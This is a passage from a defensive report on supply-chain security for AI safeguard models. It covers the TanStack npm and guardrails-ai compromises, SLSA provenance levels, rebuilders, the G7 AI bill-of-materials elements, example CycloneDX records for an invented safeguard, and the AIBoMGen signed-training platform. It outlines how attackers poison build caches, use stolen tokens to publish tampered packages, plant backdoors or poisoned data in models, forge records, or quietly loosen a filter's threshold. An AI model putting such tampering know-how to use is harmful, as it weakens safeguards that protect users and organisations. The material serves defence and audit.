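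The consequences spread well beyond TanStack's users. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes a ransom case in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). It found that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. It also hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit.

### The dispute over Level 3

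Kurmi works for StepSecurity, the company that TanStack credits with detecting the attack. The report states that the malicious packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports repeated this claim. If the claim were right, the highest build level would have failed to stop tampering during the build, which it is supposed to prevent.

The SLSA project disagreed in a post on its website. It accepts that the signatures were valid but rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, because the build platform does not guarantee isolation. The attack broke all three of the isolation rules above. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this particular route by stopping the attacker from poisoning the cache.

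The facts in TanStack's postmortem support SLSA's maintainers, though they have an obvious interest in defending their standard. Code from an outsider's proposal could write to the cache that the release job read, and code inside the release job could read the login token. A platform that allows either doesn't meet SLSA's definition of Level 3. Kurmi is also more cautious later in the report, writing only that the packages "appear to have" Level 3 provenance.

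The mistake was easy to make because the record names the builder but not the level it meets, which readers have to know already. A company that wants Level 3 therefore needs its own list of qualifying builders and has to reject packages from any others. On GitHub, developers can currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. Their users then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

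A Level 3 build platform alone would have made no difference for guardrails-ai, because the attacker had the publishing secrets and could upload a package that the platform had not built. The platform's records would have helped only if PyPI or the users had refused packages without them.

### What no build level can show

Kurmi and SLSA agree that the attestations showed which build process produced the packages, but not whether that process was doing what TanStack intended. SLSA acknowledges that this limit remains at Level 3. A Level 3 record is good evidence that the platform faithfully built a package from specific source code, but someone still has to judge the code and the build instructions.

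SLSA does not cover whether a project has configured its automated jobs safely, so it doesn't address TanStack's first mistake, which was letting a job run strangers' code with the project's own privileges. An attacker could exploit that mistake to steal other credentials even on a Level 3 platform. A build record also doesn't show whether the source has known vulnerabilities, whether the packages it depends on are compromised, or how many harmful prompts a safety library misses.

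Companies can set stricter rules for the records they accept, such as requiring a particular builder and repository. Such rules would catch a package from an unexpected source, but they would have let the TanStack packages through, because the builder, repository and workflow were the ones a customer would have listed.

### Records of source review

SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, called the Source track. It uses records of how each change entered the code, including who made it and whether the project's review rules were in force. At Level 4, the highest level in the track, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch, so one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to alter the product.

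Such records would probably have shown nothing wrong in either May incident. TanStack never accepted the attacker's proposal, and the changes that started the release jobs were genuine. The malicious lines in guardrails-ai were in the package but not in the legitimate source.

Code review matters more once a project has secured its builds, because an attacker who can't tamper with the build has a stronger reason to attack the source code. The thief who took the guardrails-ai employee's token might have tried to add the 15 lines to the public repository instead. A package built from that source would have matched it, with an accurate build record. A second reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the download instruction. A subtle change to a safety rule would be easier to miss, especially if the author described it as a fix for false alarms.

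### Independent rebuilding

A rebuilder is an independent party that builds a package from a project's public source on its own machines and offers the result for download. SLSA points out that rebuilders would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache. Users who downloaded their packages from a rebuilder would have received the clean code.

If the build is reproducible, anyone can also compare the rebuilder's package with the original. A rebuild of a TanStack package from the same commit would have lacked the large script, and a rebuild of guardrails-ai would have lacked the 15 lines, so the hashes would have differed in both cases. Rebuilding is therefore one of the few checks that would have exposed both attacks, including the one with valid attestations.

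Two builds can match even though both contain malware. An honest rebuilder will reproduce any malware in the source, and the same can happen when both parties download the same compromised dependency. Rebuilding also takes time and money, and someone has to decide what to do when an honest build fails to match.

### Alerts and waiting periods

TanStack could have detected its own compromise almost immediately. The malware broke the project's tests, so both release jobs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, but new packages still appeared on npm. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed job, which few tools provide. The first job failed eight seconds after the first packages reached npm and more than five minutes before the second batch, so an automatic block might have prevented the second batch.

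TanStack had no alert for failed jobs and learned of the attack from outside researchers 20 to 30 minutes after the packages appeared. In its postmortem, TanStack counts the broken tests as luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. An alert for failed jobs would not have caught an attacker who left the tests working.

Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only mark most of the versions as unsafe and ask npm's security team to delete them. People could still install them until they were deleted. PyPI's quarantine is faster but cruder, because it blocks a whole project at once.

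TanStack has since stopped using the risky type of automated job and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In June 2026, GitHub, which also runs npm, changed its defaults for all users to restrict less trusted jobs from altering caches that other jobs use. In May, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds each new release until a person approves it with a second login factor. That would have stopped malware from publishing with only a token from the release job. But projects have to opt in, and a busy maintainer may approve a release without inspecting it.

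A waiting period requires no action from the publisher. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the packages a project uses, has waited until an ordinary release is at least three days old before proposing it. It still proposes security fixes immediately. Researchers identified the malicious guardrails-ai release in about two hours, so a three-day wait would have been more than long enough. However, the delay applies only to updates that go through Dependabot, and a developer who installs the newest version by hand gets it immediately.

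Even if everyone waited to install new releases, detecting malware wouldn't depend on the first victims, because security companies already scan new packages automatically. StepSecurity's scanner, for example, flagged the TanStack releases. PyPI also relies on outside researchers because 700 to 800 new projects arrive every day, more than its staff can easily check (PyPI, 2026). But automated scanners look for signs of theft or remote control, so they would be less likely to flag a release that only raised a filter's threshold. That change might go unnoticed during a three-day wait.

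### Trusted tools as a way in

That attack in March was on LiteLLM, a library that lets an application send requests to models from many companies. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the attack to a compromised dependency in LiteLLM's build process, which allowed attackers to publish a version that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects access tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. A token stolen this way may have started the guardrails-ai incident, though Gurucul doesn't establish how the attacker obtained the token.

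Trivy, LiteLLM and guardrails-ai are attractive targets because developers give them a lot of access. A scanner such as Trivy often runs inside the build system, and a library such as LiteLLM needs a key for each model provider it connects to. Gurucul notes that guardrails-ai often runs alongside API keys and cloud credentials. A safety component can make an application's answers safer while giving attackers another way into the company's systems.

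Each component also depends on other packages. Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, assembled a typical AI system from 48 projects. The system declares 4,664 direct dependencies. In total it contains 11,508 packages, about 240 for each project a developer chose, and roughly 392 million lines of code.

Even a tiny risk per package adds up at this scale. If each of the 11,508 packages had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one was compromised would be

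1 − (1 − 0.00001)^11,508 ≈ 11%.

The 1-in-100,000 figure is invented, and compromises are not independent. The May campaign spread to more than 170 packages because each stolen credential could help attackers compromise more of them.

No ordinary company can check the build records, source reviews and rebuilds of 11,508 packages. SLSA proposes a verification summary, in which a verifier examines all the records for a package and signs a single verdict. Customers check that one signature and rely on the verifier for the rest. This is practical, but a careless verifier could mislead many customers at once.

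Companies also need to know quickly whether they have a package that turns out to be malicious. Mistral advised its users to look for the malicious versions in container images, package caches and private mirrors, where copies can remain long after PyPI has removed the original. With an up-to-date SBOM for each of its products, a company could have searched for guardrails-ai 0.10.1 in minutes.

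## The G7 list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

An ordinary SBOM lists software packages by name and version, so a company can search it for guardrails-ai 0.10.1. A company that runs a safeguard model may also need to search for a poisoned dataset or a base model with a backdoor, but an ordinary SBOM has no fields for those. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements*, which lists what an SBOM for an AI system should contain.

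The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote the list with the European Commission. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the work with its Italian counterpart and hosts the official copy. The agencies had published an outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), eleven months before the list.

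### A voluntary minimum

The working group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no standards or legislation, although the law in some countries may already require some of the same information. France's agency, ANSSI, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as AI develops.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list of optional elements can't serve as a minimum. They compare the G7 list unfavourably with the first American SBOM list, from 2021, which came out of an open process with industry and security researchers. Friedman knows that process well, having promoted SBOMs for years inside the US government.

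The objection about legal force is weaker than it sounds, because the general SBOM list doesn't create requirements either. CISA says so in the 2026 edition, and many companies and regulators ask for SBOMs anyway. Friedman and Leiserson argue more convincingly that some of the G7 elements are too vague for two companies to fill in the same way, which matters a great deal for safeguards.

### Seven clusters

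The working group sorts its 50 elements into seven clusters. (Friedman and Leiserson count 48, but the group's own lists add up to 50.)

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, signature, date and the tool that produced it |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, producer, data flow and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: its producer, hash, licence, lineage and training |
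| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset: its content, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, a contact policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance |

These elements add to the general SBOM list, which CISA and its partners updated two months later, in July 2026. That list has 17 fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. Ten of the 17 are new since 2021, including the component's hash and the author's signature, so for five years an SBOM could meet the American minimum without either.

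All 17 have a counterpart in the G7 list. Ten are in the metadata cluster, and the other seven describe the model: its name, version, producer, identifier, licence, hash and hash algorithm. The list's remaining 33 elements mostly cover training, datasets and the system as a whole.

CISA wants exactly one organisation listed as the producer of each component, but the G7 group allows several, because one company may train a base model and another may fine-tune it. Under the G7 list, an entry for WildGuard could name both Mistral AI and Ai2, which is more informative than naming only one.

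Neither list has a separate element for a model's distributor. CISA dropped its old "supplier name" field because people couldn't agree whether it covered distributors. Friedman and Leiserson would record both the organisation that created a model and the one that distributed it. A customer with a copy of Llama Guard from the llamas-community account could then enter "Meta" as the creator and "llamas-community" as the distributor.

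### A record for an invented safeguard

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes Larkfield Guard 8B, a safeguard model with 8 billion parameters. Larkfield fine-tuned it from Oakbase 8B, an open base model, using two datasets. Larkfield generated Dataset A with a language model, and its staff labelled the results. It bought Dataset B, a collection of real chatbot conversations, from a data broker. The contract forbids Larkfield from naming the broker, and the broker never explained where the conversations came from.

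The main entries in Larkfield's record might look like this. Every name and value is invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Cluster | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | SBOM author | Larkfield |
| Metadata | SBOM author signature | Signed by releases@larkfield.example |
| Metadata | SBOM generation context | After training |
| Models | Model name and version | Larkfield Guard 8B, version 1.2 |
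| Models | Model producer | Larkfield (fine-tuning), Oakbase Project (base model) |
| Models | Model hash value | Weights: sha256 91c4e7...5b0a |
| Models | Model description (lineage) | Fine-tuned from Oakbase 8B, version 2.0, sha256 3fd208...a61c |
| Models | Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes over the data |
| Models | Model license | Apache 2.0 |
| Datasets | Dataset A: provenance | 60,000 synthetic prompts and answers, labelled by Larkfield staff |
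| Datasets | Dataset A: hash | sha256 c05b19...27ee |
| Datasets | Dataset B: provenance | 25,000 real conversations. Supplier: withheld under contract. Original source: **unknown** |
| Datasets | Dataset B: hash | sha256 77e0c1...d94f |
| Datasets | Dataset B: sensitivity | Contains personal data, amount unknown |

CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information is more useful to customers than writing "not available" for both gaps in Dataset B would have been. Larkfield knows who the broker is but withheld the name, so a customer with a serious concern can ask for it. CISA says SBOM authors should have a process for handling such questions about security-related information, and that recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. Larkfield doesn't know the original source, so a customer would have to persuade it to ask the broker.

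Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the origin of the data will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the field for data origin and explicitly record that the information is missing, partly in the hope that visible gaps will put pressure on suppliers.

Dataset B also has a hash, although Larkfield's customers can't read the data. If researchers later find poisoned examples in a file that the broker sold to several companies, they can publish that file's hash and Larkfield's customers can look for a match. The hashes won't match if Larkfield changed the file in any way before hashing it.

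The working group describes the model hash as the hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a producer could meet the list's requirement by hashing only the weights. Changes to the tokenizer or the prompt template would then go unnoticed. Larkfield should therefore add a hash for each of those files.

Ai2 has already published enough to fill in most of the list's ten dataset elements for WildGuard, though not the hash. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard contains the information for almost none of them.

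### The record in CycloneDX

The G7 list covers what to record but not what format to use. CISA names two widely used machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and has supported machine learning models since version 1.5. The CycloneDX *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to use the current version, 1.7.

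Part of Larkfield's record could look like this in CycloneDX:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Larkfield Guard 8B",
      "version": "1.2",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Larkfield" },
      "supplier": { "name": "Hugging Face" },
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91c4e7...5b0a" }
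      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Oakbase 8B",
            "version": "2.0" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [
            { "type": "dataset",
              "name": "Dataset A",
              "description": "60,000 synthetic items" },
            { "type": "dataset",
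              "name": "Dataset B",
              "description": "25,000 conversations.
                Supplier withheld. Source unknown." }
          ]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "missed harm", "value": "0.18" },
            { "type": "false alarms", "value": "0.04" }
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A real file would contain the full hashes and keep each description on one line. The "manufacturer" made the model and the "supplier" provides it, a distinction missing from the G7 list. In the guide's example, Alibaba Cloud is the manufacturer of a Qwen model and Hugging Face is its supplier. The "pedigree" section records the lineage. To include a dataset's hash, Larkfield would list the dataset as a separate component and link to it from here.

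The words "withheld" and "unknown" are in a free-text description, so a customer with records from 50 suppliers would need a program that recognised every way of wording the same gap. CycloneDX lets organisations define their own properties, and suppliers could agree on one for this purpose, but a property that only Larkfield uses wouldn't help much.

The format can also describe the individual files that make up a model. The guide's example is a set of quantized copies of a Qwen model, each of which can have its own entry and identifier. A volunteer who compresses Larkfield Guard could therefore list the new file separately and name the original as its ancestor.

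CycloneDX also supports "citations", which record who contributed each piece of information and when. In Larkfield's record, citations could show that Larkfield supplied the training details and an outside laboratory supplied the error rates. The format can also record formal claims, with evidence for and against each one.

### The record in SPDX

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides its format into profiles for different kinds of information. According to SPDX, the AI profile covers the type of model, its field of use, its limitations and the industry standards it complies with. The dataset profile covers a dataset's type, size, collection method and preparation. The format can also record relationships between models and datasets, so Larkfield could state that its model was "trained on" Dataset B and link to that dataset's entry.

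| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Component type for models | AI profile |
| Dataset | Data component | Dataset profile |
| Lineage | Pedigree section | Relationship between two entries |
| Test results | Metrics in the model card | Metric field |
| Threshold used in a test | Custom property | Field of its own |
| Next version | 2.0, in preparation | 3.1, candidate released for testing |

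SPDX (2026) announced the 3.1 release candidate in January and warned that some features may change before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the AI and dataset profiles and an increase from 59 to 76 relationship types. The candidate also adds a "safety" profile, which was designed for documents that prove a car, aircraft or medical device meets its industry's safety standards, not for safeguard models.

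A profile for threats and controls may suit safeguards better. It could let a producer link a safeguard to the attacks it should stop. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset profiles, lists this profile as planned for the second candidate. For now, a company that needs a stable format would have to use CycloneDX 1.7 or an earlier version of SPDX.

### One line or a full entry

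Larkfield makes safeguards, so it has a commercial reason to describe its model in detail. The companies that build Larkfield Guard into their products have less reason to. Suppose an online shop uses the model to check the messages its shopping assistant receives and writes. The shop has to describe its whole system, and the G7 list has two places where it can list the safeguard.

It could use the element called "security controls". The working group's examples of AI-specific controls include "input/output filters", along with tools against prompt injection. The shop could write:

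> Security controls: encryption, access controls, input/output filters.

It could instead enter Larkfield Guard as a model, fill in all 13 elements of the models cluster, and describe both datasets. The working group says the models cluster covers "the models used by the AI system", and it mentions classifiers among the possible parts of an AI system. On a natural reading, a safeguard model belongs there. But the group doesn't say that a filter built from a model needs an entry in both places, and the list is voluntary, so the one-line version isn't clearly wrong.

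From the one-line entry, the shop's customers learn only that some kind of filter exists. They can't tell who made it or whether it contains Oakbase 8B, and they would have no reason to ask about Dataset B.

Friedman and Leiserson call "security controls" open-ended and leave guardrails out of their proposed basic list, which has nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model. They want more work on how to limit a list of guardrails and describe each one so that customers can understand it. Their caution makes sense for the full range of controls, from locked doors to staff training, but less so for safeguard models, because the fields for ordinary models already fit them well.

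Friedman and Leiserson suggest later adding a "model role" field, with values such as foundation model, fine-tuned model or embedding model, and think a standard list of roles is possible. If the list included "safeguard", this small addition would solve much of the problem. A customer could search a system's record for every safeguard in it, and would have reason to ask questions if the search found none.

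### Information without an element of its own

Even a full entry in the models cluster leaves out much of what a customer needs to judge a safeguard. The G7 list has no specific element for error rates, the decision threshold, the policy version, or the rules people followed when labelling the training data.

Customers need to know how often a safeguard misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The G7 list has two elements for measurements: "security metrics", which include robustness against manipulation, and "operational performance KPIs", which include uptime and response time. A safeguard that never went offline could score very well on the operational KPIs even if it missed half of all harmful prompts.

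The rate of missed harm fits fairly well under security metrics. The false alarm rate doesn't clearly belong under either security metrics or operational performance, and people have already interpreted these two elements differently. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), an independent machine-readable version of the list, puts accuracy and F1 under operational performance, although the working group's own text mentions neither. If two producers put the same figure in different places, a program that compares their records may miss one. It is most sensible to put both rates under security metrics, with a link to a full test record. In CycloneDX, they can go in the model card's metrics, as in the example above.

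**Decision threshold.** The threshold Larkfield chose for its test belongs in Larkfield's record, because the error rates mean little without it. SPDX 3.0 has a field for it, next to the field for the metric. The online shop may choose another threshold when it installs the model, which Larkfield can't know, so that one belongs in the shop's record. The shop could store its threshold in a configuration file and list that file, with its hash, among the components of its own system. CISA says an SBOM may include "security-relevant files such as configuration files", and this file surely qualifies, because the threshold determines how much harmful text gets through.

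**Policy version.** The policy text that defines what the safeguard should block could be listed among the system's components, as a file with a version number and a hash. If the policy is part of the prompt template, the producer can follow the CycloneDX guide's section on templates. The G7 list's "cybersecurity policy information" element doesn't fit this text because it is for a link to the producer's security.txt file, where companies tell researchers how to report a vulnerability.

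**Labelling rules.** The closest element is dataset provenance, because the working group's examples include "the data labelling steps". Larkfield could link to the instructions it gave its staff and add a hash of that document. But it could also write only "labelled by trained staff", and a customer would not know whether those staff had counted the cleaning question as harmful. Another element covers the software used to create a dataset, including labelling tools. An entry for WildGuard could name GPT-4 there.

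The G7 list therefore has a place for all four pieces of information, but a producer has to choose to include them, and a customer has to know where to look. A shared template for safeguards could specify what to include and where, without changing the list.

Some facts about a safeguard don't fit in a list of parts. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials can't capture how a system behaves at a particular moment. When Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors, a record listing the classifiers as components would still have been accurate, because only a setting had changed.

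### Incomplete and unsigned records

CISA writes that SBOM tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". It gives no figures to support this, but suggests that recipients could check the data with binary analysis, which examines the finished program for components the SBOM leaves out.

Academic research suggests more caution. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, cite earlier work in which different SBOM generators often produced different lists for the same software. The generators read files and trace dependencies by different rules. Unless the lists differ only in how they name things, at least one must be wrong or incomplete. Radanliev and colleagues don't report how large the differences were, so it is unclear how much they matter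 in practice.

Models are probably harder to list than ordinary software. A generator can find Python packages by reading a project's files, but it can't work out from a model's weights which dataset produced them, so it has to rely on what the publisher wrote. Bennet describes a tool that builds AI and dataset records from source code, user guides, Hugging Face and GitHub, and checks for conflicts between them, such as over licences. The tool might well detect the conflicting terms of use on Ai2's page for WildGuard.

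A copied model card could cause such a tool to produce a seriously wrong record. A record generated from the fake Privacy Filter's page, for example, might well have named OpenAI as the producer. The metadata cluster offers a little protection because it lists the record's author separately from the model's producer. A customer who saw that OpenAI hadn't written or signed the record would have a reason to look more closely.

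Signatures were added after the 2021 list. Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers can fake or alter an unsigned record without anyone noticing. Larkfield's signature would prevent that, but Larkfield could still sign a false statement about its own training. Software that writes the record during training can make this harder, as the next section explains.

### Records that nobody reads

Even an accurate, signed record is useless if no one consults it. ISACA's *Are AI BOMs the Future?*, a 2024 opinion column, argued that companies probably did not use SBOMs in their security work unless a regulator required them. The column includes no survey data, and SBOM use has since spread.

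Friedman made a similar point more recently in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a conversation published in September. He says that companies that once sold tools only for SBOMs have all changed direction after realising that "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". He considers SBOMs part of basic hygiene and doesn't expect them to solve every problem. According to Schleifer's *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026), he discussed on a podcast in November why knowing what is inside software is "only the beginning". Friedman advises Spice Labs, a supply-chain company that sponsored the September conversation, so he has some commercial interest in persuading people to do more with their SBOMs. His admission is still notable because he has spent a decade arguing for SBOMs.

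The G7 agencies agree with him. They write that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, and that companies have to connect it to security tools such as vulnerability scanners and to published security warnings. ANSSI also says the record makes a system secure "when combined with the right tools".

For Larkfield Guard, a tool could use the record in several ways:

1. When the online shop's server loads the model, the tool hashes the weights and compares the result with the record. A mismatch stops the model from loading.
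2. If researchers find a backdoor in Oakbase 8B, the tool searches all of the shop's records for that name or hash and finds it among the ancestors of Larkfield Guard.
3. If researchers find that a public collection of chatbot conversations is poisoned, the tool searches for that too. It finds no match, but it flags Dataset B because its source is unknown.

The third case shows why an "unknown" is worth recording. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect them if the affected component isn't in the SBOM. If Larkfield had left Dataset B out, the shop would have drawn that conclusion without good reason. Because Larkfield recorded the gap, the shop knows it has to ask.

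These searches also depend on someone publishing the warnings. For software packages, public databases such as OSV list malicious and vulnerable versions by name, so a company could find guardrails-ai 0.10.1 there. Warnings about poisoned datasets or weak safeguards are much less organised. The G7 list has an element for links to known vulnerabilities in a model. But a safeguard that misses a third of new jailbreaks may never appear in a vulnerability database, because nobody has decided that a high error rate counts as a vulnerability.

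Radanliev and colleagues built a system that makes some of these connections automatically. It extends CycloneDX, records the state of a model before, during and after it runs, and looks up each software package in public vulnerability databases. They report that 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%. They tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated research environment. It would need a separate test on a safeguard, because a safeguard's prompt template and policy may change more often than its weights.

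Customers can also benefit from records they never see. Friedman and Leiserson propose that contracts and regulations should first require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it. If Larkfield had to meet a similar requirement, the shop could ask, for example, whether anyone in Dataset B had agreed to the use of their conversations. Larkfield would have to reply that it doesn't know, and the shop could refuse to renew its contract until the broker explained where the conversations came from. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would have to trust the supplier's answer, and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification could keep suppliers honest.

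## AIBoMGen and signed records made during training

Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, wrote its bill of materials after training its safeguard, so customers have to take its word for the contents. Suppose it had also trained on Dataset C, 10,000 private messages from another of its products, and left that dataset off the list. Its signature would still be valid and every hash would still match, because a weights file doesn't list the examples used to train it. An honest company could also get the list wrong if nobody remembered which version of Dataset A went into the final run.

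CoSAI divides signed claims about a model into three categories: integrity (this is the file the signer approved), provenance (the signer made it from these inputs by this process) and other properties, such as a test score. Customers can check integrity by hashing the file and can check a test score by repeating the test. Provenance is harder to check afterwards. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* notes that developers can reliably capture many details, including the characteristics of the training data, only while training or building the model.

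AIBoMGen is an open-source platform that collects this evidence automatically. It began as a master's thesis at Ghent University in Belgium. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as a neutral observer. The developer supplies the data and settings, and the platform trains the model and writes the record.

### How in-toto records a step

AIBoMGen builds its records with in-toto, a framework for signing a record of each step in a build. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) presented it for ordinary software. SolarWinds now uses in-toto, according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts it.

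As in-toto's *Getting started* explains, the owner of a project first signs a plan called a layout. The layout lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files each step may use or produce. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link file, which records the command, the files that went in (materials) and the files that came out (products). Larkfield's link files for two steps might contain the following, with invented values:

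```
step: label       signed by: Larkfield's labelling team
  products        dataset-a.jsonl       c05b19...27ee

step: train       signed by: training platform
  materials       dataset-a.jsonl       c05b19...27ee
                  dataset-b.jsonl       77e0c1...d94f
                  oakbase-8b            3fd208...a61c
                  settings.json         a8e410...6d72
  products        larkfield-guard-8b    91c4e7...5b0a
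                  metrics.json          0bc95d...f318
```

A rule in the layout can require the Dataset A that enters training to match the one that left labelling. If someone changed the labels in between, the hashes would differ and verification would fail. Because in-toto allows any file that no rule forbids, its documentation recommends ending the rules for most steps with one that disallows everything else. Without that last rule, Dataset C could appear among the materials and verification would still pass.

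However, Dataset C might not appear in the link file at all. A link file lists only the files that the person running the command told in-toto to record, even if the command used others. Larkfield could train on three datasets, name only two of them, and still get a link file with a valid signature. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* warns that in-toto's guarantees depend heavily on the practices of whoever deploys it. AIBoMGen addresses this problem by not letting Larkfield run the command.

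### From upload to signed record

A training job on AIBoMGen goes through these steps:

1. An engineer sends the platform a model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes over the data. The engineer can't send a program or log in to the machine that does the training.
2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which downloads the files.
3. The worker trains the model by a fixed procedure that the platform's operator has approved. It does this inside a container, an isolated environment with few privileges.
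4. The worker notes the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
5. It hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the hashes in an in-toto link file and signs the file.
6. It writes a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, adds a reference to the link file, and signs that as well.
7. The platform stores the results. The engineer downloads the model and its record, and can choose to publish the record.

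The platform writes a record for every job, so users with something to hide can't skip it. It also regularly scans its own container software for known vulnerabilities with a tool called Trivy and puts a summary in the bill of materials. Attackers replaced Trivy's release tags two months after the AIBoMGen paper appeared, so the platform's operator also has to check where its security tools come from.

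Customers can upload a bill of materials to the platform, which checks the format, the signature and the link file. They can also upload a single file, such as the weights, to compare its hash with the recorded one. A cautious customer would run these checks with their own software and the platform's public key, because a compromised platform could report invalid records as valid.

### Overhead and tampering tests

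Vandendriessche and colleagues measured the extra time on one machine with a consumer graphics card. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Passes over the data | Training (seconds) | Producing the record (seconds) | Record's share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 23.9 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.7 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 | 0.2% |

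Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long training lasted, because the platform does it once, at the end. These runs differed only in the number of training passes, so they don't show how the time grows with file size. An 8-billion-parameter safeguard takes up about 16 GB at the usual precision, so hashing it at 1 GB a second, a plausible speed for a modern processor, would take about 16 seconds. That is still very little time compared with hours of fine-tuning. Storage is not a problem either, since the bill of materials was tiny compared with the trained model.

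The evidence on tampering is thinner. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to every type of artifact, but they do not give the number of attempts or a table of results. *De “voedingswaarde” van AI*, Vandendriessche's Dutch summary of the thesis, also reports that the records withstood attempted manipulation, but gives no figures.

The missing figures hardly matter for files that someone changes after the platform signs the record, because the hashes would no longer match. They matter more for attacks on the platform during training. The paper lists threats and countermeasures for these attacks but doesn't report any attempts to break out of a worker or forge a record from inside.

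### Trust in the platform

An attacker's easiest way in may be the model file that a user uploads. Files for Keras, part of the TensorFlow machine learning software, can contain a layer with its own code, which runs when a program loads the model. AIBoMGen uses TensorFlow's safe loading mode and opens models only inside a container. But Vandendriessche and colleagues leave open whether current versions of TensorFlow still let such code through. If these versions do, the researchers recommend switching to safetensors, a format that can't carry programs. Code that escaped from the container could alter the training or the record, much as the TanStack malware took over a genuine release job.

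The platform signs every user's records with the same key. Anyone who stole that key could produce a valid record for any model, including one the platform never trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest storing the key in specialised hardware and replacing it regularly.

They also suggest that a production version could give each organisation its own signing key. That would limit the damage from a stolen key, but it would weaken the platform's role as a neutral observer. Larkfield, for example, could use its key to sign a record for a model it had trained on its own machines. The platform would therefore also have to sign each record, and customers would have to insist on the platform's signature.

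The operator could also sign a false record. If Larkfield ran AIBoMGen on its own servers, customers would have little more reason to trust the record than a list Larkfield had typed by hand. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. Developers would then have to send their unreleased training data to an outside body, which many would resist. Protected hardware, explained in the section on hosted services, could reduce the need to trust the operator, and AIBoMGen's design leaves room to add it later.

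All of these safeguards depend on the ban on users' own code. Anyone who could run a program on a worker could falsify the record or avoid having one made. The ban is also the main obstacle to using the platform. The platform currently trains only TensorFlow models that classify items or predict numbers from tables or images, so it can't be used to train Larkfield Guard, Llama Guard or any other language-model safeguard. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept that isn't meant for production.

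Adding support for fine-tuning language models looks feasible, because fine-tuning often follows a standard procedure with a few settings. Nemotron 3.5's LoRA training, for example, would need a base model, a dataset and values such as the learning rate. A developer with a new training method would have to wait for the operator to approve it. Training a large base model this way is much less realistic, because few outside platforms would have enough computing power.

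### Larkfield Guard with a training record

Suppose an agency ran a version of AIBoMGen that could fine-tune language models, and Larkfield used it to train its safeguard. Customers who trusted the agency could use the record to settle some of Larkfield's claims but not others.

| Larkfield's claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning used the files listed as Datasets A and B and no others | Yes, from the record |
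| Fine-tuning started from Oakbase 8B | Yes, by comparing the recorded hash with the one Oakbase's makers publish |
| The run made three passes over the data | Yes, from the recorded settings |
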